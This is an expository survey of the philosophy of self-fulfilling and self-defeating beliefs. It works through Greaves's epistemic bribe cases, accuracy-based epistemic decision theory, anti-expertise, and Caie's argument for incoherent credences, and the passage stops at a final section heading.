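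He then describes Friedrich, who keeps careful records of his workdays. They are rarely terrible, and when one is, it is almost always because he firmly believed it would be. The belief depresses him, which ruins the day. After a terrible day he has to see his therapist during the next day's lunch break, his only free time. Tomorrow he is due to have lunch with his in-laws. If he cancelled, they would be so upset that he would have to buy them an expensive gift certificate, and his budget is tight.

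Marxen supposes that the chance of a terrible day is 0.05. If Friedrich comes to expect a terrible day, the chance of one is 0.99, and if he comes to expect that the day won't be terrible, the chance that he is right is 0.96. If he always forms one expectation or the other, these figures are consistent when the chance that he will expect a terrible day is about 1%, since 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.04 ≈ 0.05.

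If a terrible day were probable, Friedrich should call his therapist now and cancel lunch. But the chance is only 0.05, which doesn't justify upsetting his in-laws. So by the principle about action, it isn't rational for him to believe that the day will be terrible, although he would almost certainly be right if he did. Yet a rule that told him to form whichever belief was most likely to be true once he held it would favour this belief, by 0.99 to 0.96. Marxen gives a similar example about a recovering alcoholic who would relapse if he firmly believed he would. He shouldn't ask his boss for leave and his family for money to pay for a clinic while a relapse remains very unlikely.

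A bet extends the argument to any improbable proposition that belief would make true. Suppose Friedrich can bet £10 at even odds on whether the day will be terrible, and that taking the bet won't affect what he believes. Betting on a terrible day would gain him £6 on average if the chance of one were 0.8, but lose him £9 if it were 0.05. Marxen concludes that it is plausibly never rational to believe such a proposition. He suggests that epistemic rationality guides people to propositions that are likely to be true whether or not they believe them, and that it usually leads them to true beliefs only because it does this.

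These cases don't count against Antill's view the way they count against the simple argument for permission. Antill would hardly advise Friedrich to expect a terrible day, since it would be best if his day went well. Antill and Marxen disagree more clearly when the improbable outcome is a good one. Suppose a singer's auditions are sure to go well when she expects them to, but she rarely does, so only 10% of them go well. Antill's view implies that she ought to expect her next audition to go well. Marxen's implies that this expectation isn't rational, since it isn't rational for her to turn down other work on a 10% chance of success.

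Someone who sides with the singer can question the principle about action. Much of its appeal comes from cases like Evan's, where the exit is fastest whether or not he believes Rishonda. For the singer, though, turning down other work is foolish while she expects to fail, and may be sensible once she expects to succeed. Her defender could say that it is rational for her to form the belief and then act on it, but not to act on it without forming it. The principle rules this out because it lets a person form a belief only if she may already act on it.

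A drawback of this reply is that it also applies to Friedrich. If he expected a terrible day, he would have excellent evidence of one, and he would be right to cancel lunch. A defender of the simple argument has to say that the belief has no epistemic fault, and that Friedrich should avoid it only because it would ruin his day. That position is consistent, but it means someone can be epistemically rational in believing what his own careful records make very unlikely.

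### Adding an alternative

In *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Marxen raises a different objection, which doesn't depend on any link between belief and action. If it is rational to believe that it will rain, it is surely also rational to believe that it will either rain or snow, since the second claim is true whenever the first is and so can't be less likely. More generally, if it is rational to believe one claim, it is also rational to believe that either that claim or another is true. Marxen argues that this principle, an example of what philosophers call a closure principle, conflicts with the principle that whatever is likely if believed is rational to believe.

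The toothbrush example shows how a clash might arise. Suppose there is a 2% chance that you will never use your brush again, and a one in a million chance that you will win the lottery this week. You know that if you believed you would never use the brush again, you would throw it away, so by the "likely if believed" principle it is rational for you to believe this. By the closure principle, it is then also rational to believe that either you will never use the brush again or you will win the lottery. But believing only this longer claim wouldn't lead you to throw the brush away, so the claim's chance of being true would stay barely above 2%. It would be strange if you could rationally believe something that would still be about 98% likely to be false once you believed it.

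Marxen keeps the closure principle and rejects the idea that it is rational to believe whatever is likely to be true if believed. Silva (2023), by contrast, holds in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* that at least some self-fulfilling beliefs are rational to form and hold without strong evidence, and denies that this conflicts with a compelling closure principle. If he is right, it can be rational to believe a proposition without first having enough evidence for it, contrary to what most philosophers of knowledge have assumed.

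At least one version of closure is compatible with self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose you first believe that you will never use the brush again, and then infer that either you will never use it again or you will win the lottery. By the time you draw the inference, you are about to throw the brush away, and the longer claim is almost certainly true. You go wrong only if you believe the longer claim without first believing the shorter one. So we can reject a closure principle about what a person may come to believe, and accept one about what she may infer from rational beliefs she already holds.

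The weaker principle covers most of what people use closure for, since they normally add alternatives to things they already believe. But it implies something that seems obviously wrong, that a person who would be allowed to believe a bold claim can be forbidden to believe a more cautious claim that follows from it. This would be absurd if whether a belief is rational depended only on how well the present evidence supports it. Defenders of self-fulfilling belief have to say that it also depends on what holding the belief would do, which Marxen disputes.

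### Does the beach case settle the matter?

The forum post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* suggests that there is not much of a problem, because a belief about going to the beach is true or false in the same way as a belief about the colour of snow. This also holds for self-fulfilling beliefs. The farmer's belief that it will rain is true if and only if it rains, whatever causes the rain. But someone can know what would make a belief true and still not know whether to hold it.

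The post also has a good answer to this in the beach case, because it treats the belief as a result of the decision to go. The speaker can think about the weather and how much work she has to do, decide, and then treat her decision as evidence about her evening. She never has to choose a belief. If the sea looks rough and she changes her mind, she has new evidence and should change her belief to match.

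The claim that prompted the post had a harder example, that someone who believes deep down that he is confident will be confident, and someone who believes deep down that he isn't won't be. He can't settle this by making a decision first, as he could with a trip to the beach, because on this account the belief makes him confident. Examining himself, as a traveller would examine the snow, wouldn't help either, because he would find whatever he expected to find. James's climber is in much the same position. He can decide to jump, but that doesn't settle whether he will get across, which depends partly on whether he believes he will.

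The post also mentions the view that decisions don't change the world, and that a person making a decision only learns which world she lives in. If so, there is already a fact about what the farmer will believe and whether it will rain. One commenter objects that nobody should assume determinism just to make a problem go away, and the writer replies that there are independent reasons to accept it. Even if there are, determinism doesn't help the farmer decide what to believe, because she can't consult the fact that she will believe it will rain and her crop will survive, if it is one, while she is making up her mind.

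## Should a believer accept one error in order to be right about much else?

The farmer's belief about rain changes what it is about. A belief can also change other facts, so someone may be able to make many of her other beliefs true by getting one wrong. Whether she should is a problem in epistemic decision theory, which treats credences as options and ranks them by their expected accuracy.

### Choosing credences for their accuracy

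Ordinary decision theory ranks actions by expected utility, the average value of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. Epistemic decision theory replaces utility with accuracy. One credence is better than another only if it is closer to the truth, so a belief gets no credit for being comforting.

Philosophers developed epistemic utility theory to explain why people should follow certain rules. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* discusses two. Probabilism is the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability, so that someone's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. Conditionalisation is the rule that someone who learns a fact should adopt the credences she already had on the supposition that it was true. The most familiar arguments for these rules are that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money overall. That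 gives people a financial reason to follow the rules, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the beliefs themselves.

Accuracy seems to supply a better reason to obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain and also 0.4 that it won't. Whatever the weather, one credence is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so his Brier score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. A credence of 0.5 in each would score 0.50 whether or not it rains, and a lower score is better. In 1998 James Joyce proved that, for a range of measures of accuracy, any credences that break the laws of probability have an alternative that is more accurate whatever happens.

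The argument assumes that the forecaster's credences have no effect on the weather. Konek and Levinstein compare this assumption to a condition in Leonard Savage's decision theory, which applies only when the probabilities of the possible states of the world don't depend on what the agent does. In their example of what goes wrong without the condition, a man reasons that tonight he will either eat heartily or go hungry, and that either way he would rather not pay for gas. So he leaves the oven off every evening, forgetting that whether he eats depends on the oven.

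When a credence does affect its own subject, we can score it against the chance that it brings about. If Alice's credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x, so her expected score is

(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x · x² = (1 − x)³ + x³.

This comes to 0.73 at credences of 0.1 and 0.9, and is lowest at 1/2, her only fixed point, where it is 0.25. For Bob at the chasm, the same calculation gave x(1 − x), which is lowest at 0 and 1, although all of his credences are fixed points. If he should have a credence with the best expected score, he must be certain that he will get across or certain that he will fall. A credence of 0.6 would then be irrational, even though it would match his chance exactly. Greaves, who devised both cases, finds both answers appealing, but Carr reports that she considers the demand for certainty correct.

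### An epistemic bribe

In Greaves's case Imps, Emily sees a child in front of her, while ten other children who can read her mind are in a summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2. Each therefore has a chance of 1/2 of coming out if she is certain of what she sees, but all ten will come out if she can somehow become certain that there is no child in front of her.

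Suppose Emily trusts her eyes, so her penalty for the visible child is 0. Her best credence about each hidden child is 1/2, which is off by 1/2 whatever the child does. That gives a squared error of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 for all ten. If she instead denies that the visible child is there, she gets a penalty of 1 for that belief, but she can then be certain, correctly, that the other ten will come out, so her total is only 1. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe.

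Whether the bribe pays depends on how many children are hiding. With n hidden children, and with Emily's credences about them matching their chances, her expected score is

(1 − x)² + n(1 − x/2)(x/2) = 1 + (n − 4) · x(2 − x)/4.

The last fraction rises steadily from 0 when x is 0 to 1/4 when x is 1. So with fewer than four hidden children, Emily does best to be certain of the child she sees. With exactly four, every credence in that child gives the same score, and with more than four, she does best to have a credence of 0. She gains little by going halfway. With ten hidden children, a credence of 1/2 only lowers her score from 2.5 to about 2.1.

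The threshold of four is specific to the Brier score, but Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure of accuracy, there is a possible case where accepting one error would make a believer more accurate overall. Yet it seems irrational for Emily to deny that the child is there when she is looking straight at it, however many other children she would then be right about.

### Evidence, causes and deliberation

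People who study practical decisions also had to drop Savage's condition, and they disagree about how to do so. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by what choosing it indicates, while causal decision theorists judge it by what it would cause.

Konek and Levinstein illustrate the difference with a man who wakes up on a roof with a rifle and no memory, while government snipers wait to shoot a tyrant in the square below. He may be a lone assassin, whose plot the tyrant's guards have almost certainly discovered, or a patsy whom the government put there to take the blame. If he finds that he has the nerve to shoot, he is probably the assassin. In that case the guards have probably taken extra precautions, and the tyrant is more likely to survive. So shooting is evidence that the tyrant will live, even though the shot itself can only make him more likely to die.

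Greaves applies both theories to credences. They agree about Alice, Bob and Emily, because in each case the credence changes the chance and, to someone who knows this, is also evidence about it. They disagree about a case she calls Embezzlement. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague is guilty. The colleague is very good at predicting Charlie's beliefs, and the more confident he expected Charlie to be of his guilt, the more likely he is to have scrambled some files. If he did, each claim in them is as likely to be false as true. Otherwise the claims are all true. Charlie has now read the files.

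On the evidential theory, Charlie should believe that the colleague is innocent if the files contain enough claims, since that belief would be a sign that the files are reliable. On the causal theory, Charlie gains nothing by being wrong about the colleague, because the belief can't unscramble the files.

The causal theory has its own difficulty here. If Charlie initially thinks there is an even chance of scrambling, the best credence in each claim, on this theory, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But once Charlie is certain of the colleague's guilt, that certainty is strong evidence of scrambling, so 0.75 is too high. In a deliberational version of the theory, Charlie takes account of such evidence and reconsiders until the credences settle. Charlie ends up certain of the colleague's guilt, with a credence of about 0.5 in each claim, which looks right.

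None of this helps with Emily. The hidden children haven't yet decided what to do, and her credence will affect their decision. Deliberating longer won't change her calculation either, since she already knows what chance goes with each credence. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, note that Imps is the only one of Greaves's five cases that is a problem for every version of the theory Greaves considers.

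### Judging the state instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein think the trouble comes from confusing the act of adopting certain credences with the state of having them. They judge an act by its consequences and a belief by how well it fits the world, in line with their reading of direction of fit.

They make this precise with a single rule, which is to prefer whichever option you estimate to have the highest value. The value of an act A, if w turns out to be the actual world, is

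[c(w if A) / c(w)] × u(w).

Here u(w) is how much the person wants w to be actual, c(w) is her credence that it is, and c(w if A) is how likely she thinks it would be if she did A. The fraction measures how much A helps to bring w about. To estimate the value of the act, she multiplies its value in each world by c(w) and adds up the results. The two occurrences of c(w) cancel, leaving the sum of c(w if A) × u(w), which is the formula causal decision theorists already use. The value of a state of belief in w is its accuracy there, with no fraction, because helping to bring w about adds nothing to a belief's value.

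Emily's case shows how much the two kinds of evaluation can differ. The table gives the expected Brier scores of three sets of credences for two possible chances that the hidden children will come out.

| Emily's credences | Each hidden child has a chance of 1/2 | Each hidden child has a chance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible child 1, each hidden child 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Visible child 0, each hidden child 1 | 6 | 1 |
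| Visible child 1, each hidden child 1 | 5 | 0 |

We have to compare the acts across columns, because what Emily does affects the children. If she trusts her eyes, their chance is 1/2 and she scores 2.5. If she takes the bribe, their chance is 1 and she scores 1. Lower scores are better, so taking the bribe is the better act for someone who wants only accuracy.

We compare states of belief within one column. If Emily trusts her eyes, each hidden child has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and no other credences would fit the world better than hers. The bribed credences would score 6. If she has taken the bribe, the hidden children are certain to come out. Her credences then score 1, but a credence of 1 in every child would score 0, so she has to admit that other credences fit the world better. Konek and Levinstein hold that a person is epistemically irrational if and only if she prefers some other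 state of belief to her own, or ought to, given her evidence. By this standard, Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe and rational if she doesn't.

Emily could never get the score of 0, because if she admitted that the visible child was there, the hidden children's chance would fall back to 1/2. Konek and Levinstein accept that she would lose accuracy by changing her mind, but regard this as a practical reason not to. They compare her to someone who has good evidence that his partner is cheating on him but would be better off not believing it.

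A reason can be practical even when it concerns only accuracy, because many acts affect how accurate someone's beliefs will be, including building a particle collider and reading your sister's diary. Nobody is epistemically irrational for leaving the diary closed, even if reading it would have corrected a dozen false beliefs. This is a strong argument that causing accuracy is different from believing rationally.

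The verdict on Emily needs an extra assumption. The Brier score is strictly proper, so if Emily has convinced herself that there is no child in front of her, her own calculation of expected accuracy will favour that belief. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle, Deference to Chance, on which a person who knows the chances but has different credences should estimate accuracy from the chances. They admit that the principle isn't fully general, because it fails if someone offers a bribe for having inaccurate credences about the chances themselves. The principle also requires Emily to know, in some sense, that the child is there while being certain that it isn't, which is a strange condition to be in whatever we think about accuracy.

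The same standard gives a plausible answer for Alice. At any credence other than 1/2, she knows that her chance of promotion differs from her credence, so she ought to prefer a different state. In general, when a credence affects only the proposition it is about, the states that meet the standard are exactly the fixed points. Konek and Levinstein thus derive from accuracy the same requirement that Reaber derived from the Principal Principle.

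This means that any credence is rational for Bob. That seems better than requiring him to be certain of something, especially if being certain that he will fall would satisfy the requirement. But it doesn't help him decide how confident to be. Konek and Levinstein accept this too, because they take epistemic rationality to be primarily about which states are acceptable, not about what to do. They also accept that sometimes no state is acceptable, as in a case like one of Michael Caie's with no fixed point.

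### What the calculation measures

Carr also thinks that rational belief should fit the world rather than change it, but she doubts that accuracy can explain why. The score of 0 in the table is the distance between a list of credences and the facts about eleven children. But Emily couldn't have those credences while all the hidden children were certain to come out, so the score doesn't measure how accurate she would be. Carr concludes that calculations of this kind apply to sets of credences as mathematical objects, not to anybody's beliefs.

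She sharpens the problem with a case much like Bob's. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Suppose your credence is 0.5. You know that if you became certain of success, you would succeed, and your credence would be perfectly accurate. But if we hold the chance at 0.5, the expected inaccuracy of being certain is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 you would expect from staying as you are. Normally, if you know what value something will have, you should expect that value. So this calculation doesn't give the accuracy you can expect from becoming certain.

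Carr thinks this leaves supporters of epistemic decision theory with a dilemma. If they judge credences by the accuracy that would result from adopting them, they can explain epistemic rules as ways of pursuing the truth. But they must then give up conditionalisation, which may require a credence of 0.5 in the handstand when only 0 or 1 would be perfectly accurate. If they hold the chances fixed, they can keep conditionalisation, but they can't justify it by saying that it brings people closer to the truth, because in the handstand case it doesn't.

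Carr would keep conditionalisation and probabilism but give up the idea that rational people aim at accuracy. What the teacher tells you is perfectly balanced between success and failure, so it would be strange if it supported certainty that you will succeed and certainty that you will fail, but nothing in between. A rational person might also learn from a brain scan that she tends to stay uncertain in situations like this, and it would be odd if she had to ignore that. So evidence and accuracy can favour different credences, and on Carr's view it is rational to follow the evidence. Philosophers would then need some other argument for the two rules.

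Konek and Levinstein, who had seen this objection in an earlier draft, respond with an analogy. Suppose you want to give your partner a birthday present that matches what she wants. You could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. This would probably produce a closer match than paying attention to her and making your best guess, but it is the wrong way to do it. Epistemic rules are likewise supposed to make our credences accurate by fitting them to the world, and it doesn't count against the rules that we could sometimes get more accuracy by other means.

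The analogy makes their view easier to accept, but it also supports part of Carr's complaint. If the match were all that mattered in a present, the pill would be fine. We object to it because we care how the match comes about. Similarly, the value of accuracy doesn't by itself explain why Emily shouldn't make her beliefs accurate by influencing the children. The explanation also needs the claim that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, which is plausible but means that accuracy alone no longer justifies the rules.

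### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson deny that Emily would gain accuracy by taking the bribe, which both sides have so far assumed. The score covered only eleven propositions, one for each child, but her credences in those commit her to credences in many others. One of these is the proposition that the visible child is there if and only if the first hidden child comes out. If Emily trusts her eyes, her credence in this is 0.5, which is also its chance. If she takes the bribe, her credence falls to 0, but the proposition becomes certain to be true. Some of her other credences become more accurate. For example, her credence that the first two hidden children will both come out rises from 0.25 to 1, and they do come out.

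To count everything fairly, Joyce and Weatherson consider all 2¹¹, or 2,048, complete descriptions of which of the eleven children are outside. They prove that scoring Emily on these descriptions ranks her options in the same order as scoring her on every proposition that can be built from them.

If she trusts her eyes, she rules out the 1,024 descriptions on which the visible child is absent and gives each of the others a credence of 1/1,024. One of them is true, so her score is

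(1 − 1/1,024)² + 1,023 × (1/1,024)² = 1,023/1,024,

or slightly less than 1. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a false description, on which all the hidden children are outside and the visible child isn't there. This costs her 1. She also gives no credence to the true description, which costs another 1, for a total of 2. More hidden children wouldn't make the bribe any better, since trusting her eyes always scores below 1 and taking the bribe always scores 2. In fact, on the Brier score no credences that obey the laws of probability can do worse than hers. Joyce and Weatherson show that she also loses by taking the bribe on many other measures of accuracy.

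Their way of counting makes sense in ordinary cases too. Suppose two forecasters predict the week's weather. Ankita is certain that there will be one storm, with a 75% chance of it coming on Wednesday and a 25% chance on Thursday. Bojan is certain that every day will be dry. The storm comes on Thursday. If we add up their squared errors for each day, Bojan gets 1 and Ankita gets 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, so he does better, although she was right that a storm was coming. If we instead add up their squared errors over complete descriptions of the week, Ankita still gets 1.125 but Bojan gets 2, so she does better.

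This is a good reply to the bribe as Greaves describes it, but the proof covers only people who become certain of a completely specific falsehood. Joyce and Weatherson suspect that believers can often gain accuracy by departing from their evidence in less extreme ways. The Imps case itself bears them out. If Emily's credence in the visible child is x, her expected score over the 2,048 descriptions is

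1 + [(1 − x/2)² + (x/2)²]¹⁰ × (1 − 4x + 2x²).

This is about 0.999 when she trusts her eyes and 2 when she takes the full bribe, but it is lowest, at about 0.994, when x is close to 0.4. So if accuracy is all that matters, she would still do better, though only very slightly, by doubting the existence of a child she can plainly see.

Joyce and Weatherson describe a more tempting offer. Ankita has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions, and knows that these are their chances. If she raises her 0.9 to 0.91, the other proposition will become certain to be true, and she can be certain of it. They don't try to settle this case, but they say that accepting such an offer may be impossible, and that the intuition against accepting it is weaker than in Emily's case. They also suggest that the theory should require credences that constitute being accurate now, rather than credences that cause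 accuracy. This is close to Konek and Levinstein's distinction between states and acts, and it may be needed. A change of 0.01 is less outrageous than denying what is in front of you, but Ankita's reason for making it is the same kind as Emily's.

### Trading one truth for others

The philosopher Selim Berker objects to accepting an error for the sake of true beliefs about other things, however large the gain. He thinks a belief's epistemic standing does not depend on whether it leads to such beliefs. Joyce and Weatherson explain that he models this on the familiar objection in ethics that it is wrong to harm one person to benefit others. Berker calls the corresponding idea about belief the "separateness of propositions".

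Carr notes that his target includes reliabilism as well as epistemic decision theory. Reliabilism is roughly the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. She also reports an example of his that involves no exchange. A patient has an illness from which 80% of people don't recover, but she will recover if she believes she will. The belief would certainly be true, but she doesn't seem epistemically required to have it.

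Joyce and Weatherson reply that if Berker were right, people could refuse good advice. Suppose Bojan has a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. He would improve his total accuracy by raising both to 0.5. But one of the propositions is false, and raising his credence in it makes that credence less accurate. If he must never accept a loss of accuracy about one proposition for a gain elsewhere, he can reject the advice to raise both. Joyce and Weatherson suspect that he could reject every other argument for probabilism in the same way, since these arguments all depend on features of his credences taken together.

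Bojan doesn't know which of his credences will get worse, while Emily does. Joyce and Weatherson don't think this matters, because if it is wrong to harm a particular person for the greater good, it is also wrong to harm whoever fits some description. But the cases also differ because rain and no rain are the two answers to a single question, so any evidence for one is evidence against the other. This gives Bojan a reason to make his credences coherent that doesn't depend on his total score. Emily has no such reason to deny that the visible child is there in order to be right about ten others. Berker could therefore forbid trading accuracy on one question for accuracy on another and still let Bojan take the advice.

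We may not need such a principle to explain what is wrong with Emily's bribe. If we hold the chances fixed, as Konek and Levinstein do when they compare states, her total Brier score is lowest when each credence equals the chance of its proposition. A less accurate credence about the visible child can improve her score for the others only if we also count its effect on what the hidden children do.

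## What if no belief would be accurate once it was held?

If Emily trusts her eyes, her credences match the chances they produce, but some people have no such option. In a case that the American philosopher Roy Sorensen published in 1987, a student will stop studying and fail his exam if he becomes sure of passing, but will pass if he stays unsure. He knows this about himself, so while he is unsure, he can work out that he will pass.

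The student's confidence is self-defeating because holding it makes it false. Philosophers call someone an anti-expert about a proposition if it is true exactly when she doesn't believe it. Tal and Silva use a purer example, based on one from the medieval logician John Buridan, in which Galileo considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" (B). If he believes B, it is false. If he believes that B is false, and so doesn't believe B, then B is true and he is wrong. If he forms no opinion, B is true, and he has conclusive evidence for it because he knows that he doesn't believe it.

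This problem can arise without a self-referential sentence. The philosopher Earl Conee imagined a thirtieth-century brain physiologist who knows that a person's "N-fibres" all fire if and only if the person, on first considering whether they all fire, judges that they don't. When the physiologist first asks himself about his own fibres, either answer will be wrong.

### Evidence that Galileo can't use

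Evidentialism is the view that what a person may rationally believe depends only on her evidence. On the simplest version, a belief is rational if and only if the evidence strongly supports it. Galileo's evidence establishes B, so on this version he may rationally believe it. But it hardly seems rational to believe something when you know that believing it will make it false.

One response is to accept that Galileo has no rational option. This means giving up the appealing idea that every situation allows at least one rational attitude. Sorensen instead denied that anyone could have enough evidence that a proposition is true if and only if she doesn't believe it. Tal and Silva find this implausible, and the student's case supports them, since he could learn from years of exam results how confidence affects him.

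Conee thinks Galileo should withhold judgement. Conee distinguishes having evidence that establishes a truth from having sufficient grounds for accepting it. On his view, evidence gives someone a reason to believe a proposition only if believing it could contribute to her knowledge. If Galileo believed B, he would lose his evidence for it, so he could never know it. He gives up no knowledge by withholding judgement, and he avoids every error.

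Tal and Silva turn this into a rule: a belief is rational if and only if the evidence strongly supports it and the person is in a position to know it. They apply the rule to self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose a woman knows that a proposition is true if and only if she believes it, and her other evidence is evenly balanced. Under the rule, she should withhold judgement. But once she does, she knows that she doesn't believe the proposition, so she knows it is false and should disbelieve it. She has to adopt an attitude that she knows she must drop at once. Simple evidentialism had the same defect in Galileo's case, since he had to believe B and then immediately stop.

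A defender of the rule could say that Galileo would be worse off under simple evidentialism, because he would have to keep changing his mind forever. Tal and Silva answer that B is about what he believes now, and nobody is irrational for repeatedly changing her mind about whether it is raining now. They also describe a case in which their own rule requires many changes. In that case, a high credence guarantees that a proposition is true, a low one guarantees that it is false, and in between, the proposition's chance is always one ten-millionth above the credence. If "high" begins at 0.9, someone who starts at 0.5 has to raise her credence about four million times.

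The comparison with rain is not very convincing. Someone who looks out of the window can be right about the rain for as long as it lasts, but Galileo is wrong about B whenever he has an opinion about it.

A simpler rule drops the requirement of evidential support, so that a belief is rational if and only if the evidence puts the person in a position to know it. Galileo still can't rationally believe B, and the woman may believe or disbelieve her proposition, because either way her belief would be knowledge. The drawback is that no false belief is rational, however good the evidence for it. Tal and Silva consider a weaker rule, on which a belief is rational unless the person has good reason to think she isn't in a position to know it. But a one-year-old has no concept of knowledge and can't have such a reason, so it would be rational for her to believe anything.

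### Not knowing one's own mind

Another response is to deny that people always know what they believe. The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that nobody can have coherent beliefs, know what those beliefs are, and be confident that she is an anti-expert.

Someone is an anti-expert about a proposition if it is true when her credence in it is below 1/2, and false otherwise. Suppose she knows her credence is 0.8. Then she is an anti-expert only if the proposition is false, and her credence in that is 0.2. If she knows her credence is 0.3, she is an anti-expert only if the proposition is true, and her credence in that is 0.3. Whatever her credence, if she knows it, she can't be more than 50% confident that she is an anti-expert. Anyone who is certain of it must be either incoherent or unsure of her own credence.

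People are often unsure how confident they are. The student may feel certain of passing without noticing it, and then his beliefs needn't conflict. But he will still fail the exam, and his beliefs would conflict if a friend pointed out his confidence.

### A case for incoherence

In *Paradox and Belief* (2011), Caie argued that some treatments of paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" have surprising consequences for what rational people believe. In 2013 he argued that a rational person's credences should sometimes break the laws of probability.

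Let A be the proposition that a certain woman's credence in A is below 1/2. If her credence in A is x and her credence in not-A is y, her Brier score is

(1 − x)² + y² if x is below 1/2, because A is then true,

x² + (1 − y)² if x is 1/2 or more, because A is then false.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Is A true? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | No | 0.72 |
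| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

Her best coherent credences are 0.5 in each proposition, which give her a score of 0.5. If she keeps her credence in A at 0.5 but becomes certain of not-A, her score improves to 0.25. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.5, but no other pair scores as well. Caie concludes that if rationality requires her to get as close to the truth as she can, it requires her to be incoherent.

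This seems to contradict Joyce's theorem that incoherent credences always have an alternative that is more accurate whatever happens. For the pair (0.5, 1), one alternative is (0.25, 0.75). Its inaccuracy score is 0.125 rather than 0.25 if A is false, and 1.125 rather than 1.25 if A is true. But if the woman adopts it, her credence in A drops below 1/2 and A becomes true, so her score worsens from 0.25 to 1.125. The theorem holds the truth of A fixed while the credences vary, but she can't hold it fixed when she changes her own credences.

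Her best-scoring credences are also odd because she is certain that A is false, yet has a credence of 1/2 in it. This isn't uncertainty in any ordinary sense. She keeps the credence at 1/2 because lowering it would make A true, so it seems to function as a directive state rather than a descriptive one.

### Replies to Caie

The problem with A can also arise without self-reference. In Carr's version, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at most 1/2. Unlike in A, the threshold includes 1/2 itself, so the most accurate credences are 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. Like those in A, they are incoherent and score 0.25.

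Joyce replied in 2013 that we can approve of an act without approving of the state it leads to. He compared Caie's case to a version of Newcomb's problem in which a player can take the predictor's box alone or with a second box that holds a small sum. The predictor has put a fortune in its box only if it expected the player to leave the second one. Causal decision theorists think the player should take both boxes, because his choice can't affect what is already in them. But they also think that if someone had offered him, before the prediction, a pill that would make him leave the second box, he should have taken it, even though leaving the box would then be irrational. Similarly, adopting incoherent credences might be the right act even if they are irrational to have.

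Carr doubts that this reply works for the earlier handstand case, in which your chance of success equals your confidence. Someone who wants to be accurate there should become certain, and the resulting credences are fine considered on their own. The only complaint is that, given her evidence, she shouldn't have moved to them from a credence of 0.5. But that is a complaint about the act she should perform to be accurate, so we can't approve of the act and criticise only the resulting state. Carr is more cautious about Caie's kind of case. No credences there are both coherent and stable, and since neither incoherence nor instability is attractive, the example gives little support to either side.

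In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore also thinks we shouldn't dismiss the problem as a mere product of self-reference. She considers the sentence π, "The probability of π is less than 1/2". This sentence makes the laws of probability inconsistent with introspection, the principle that a person is certain of her own credences. If a person's credence in π is at least 1/2, she is certain that it is, so she is certain that π is false, and her credence in π is 0. If it is below 1/2, she is certain of that, so her credence in π is 1. Campbell-Moore proposes to state introspection using the truth of sentences about the person's credences, and shows that the principle is then consistent.

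This may well be the right treatment of π, which is closely related to "this sentence is false", but it doesn't seem to help with the handstand. Whether you manage a handstand and whether your credence that you will is above 1/2 are ordinary facts. If you are certain of your credence and of what the teacher told you, the contradiction returns without any self-referential sentence.

Caie's approach also has consequences for more familiar beliefs, one of which Carr discusses in *Against the Truth Norm*. Clinton Castro and Olav Vassend use a similar argument to conclude that it is always irrational for someone with credences of 1/2 in a proposition p and 1/2 in not-p to be certain that nobody's credence in p is above 1/2. But many people are in roughly this position whenever they watch a fair coin being tossed, and they seem rational.

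### Why the jump matters

In Caie's case, the response function gives a chance of 1 for every credence below 1/2 and a chance of 0 for every credence of 1/2 or more. Its graph never meets the diagonal, where chance equals credence, so the function has no fixed point.

A response function without jumps always has one. Suppose that f is continuous and gives a chance between 0 and 1 for each credence between 0 and 1. Let g(x) = f(x) − x, which is the amount by which the chance exceeds the credence. Then

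g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0, and

g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0.

If g is continuous, it must equal zero at some credence c, because it starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero. At that credence, f(c) = c. In Caie's case, g is not continuous. It approaches +1/2 as the credence rises towards 1/2, then jumps to −1/2 without passing through zero.

The drop can be very steep as long as it has no gap. Suppose the chance falls in a straight line from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at a credence of 0.51. Then a credence of 0.5 produces a chance of 0.5, just as it does for Alice in the Promotion case. But that credence is much harder for a person to hit, because a credence of 0.505 produces a chance of only 0.25.

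Most people have credences in many propositions at once, and each credence may affect several chances. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved a theorem that covers this case. It applies to any region of finite-dimensional space that is bounded, includes its edges and contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Every continuous function from such a region to itself has a fixed point, which is a point the function maps to itself. The coherent credences over a finite list of propositions form such a region. So if the resulting chances vary continuously with the credences, at least one coherent set of credences matches the chances it produces.

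Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to rules that pair each point with a set of points instead of a single point. Each set must contain at least one point and the whole line segment between any two of its points, and the rule's graph must include its own limits. To apply this to Caie's jump, we would pair a credence of 1/2 with every chance from 0 to 1. Those chances include 1/2, so 1/2 would be a fixed point. But this would change the case, since in Caie's version A is false when the woman's credence is 1/2.

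### Forecasts that people read

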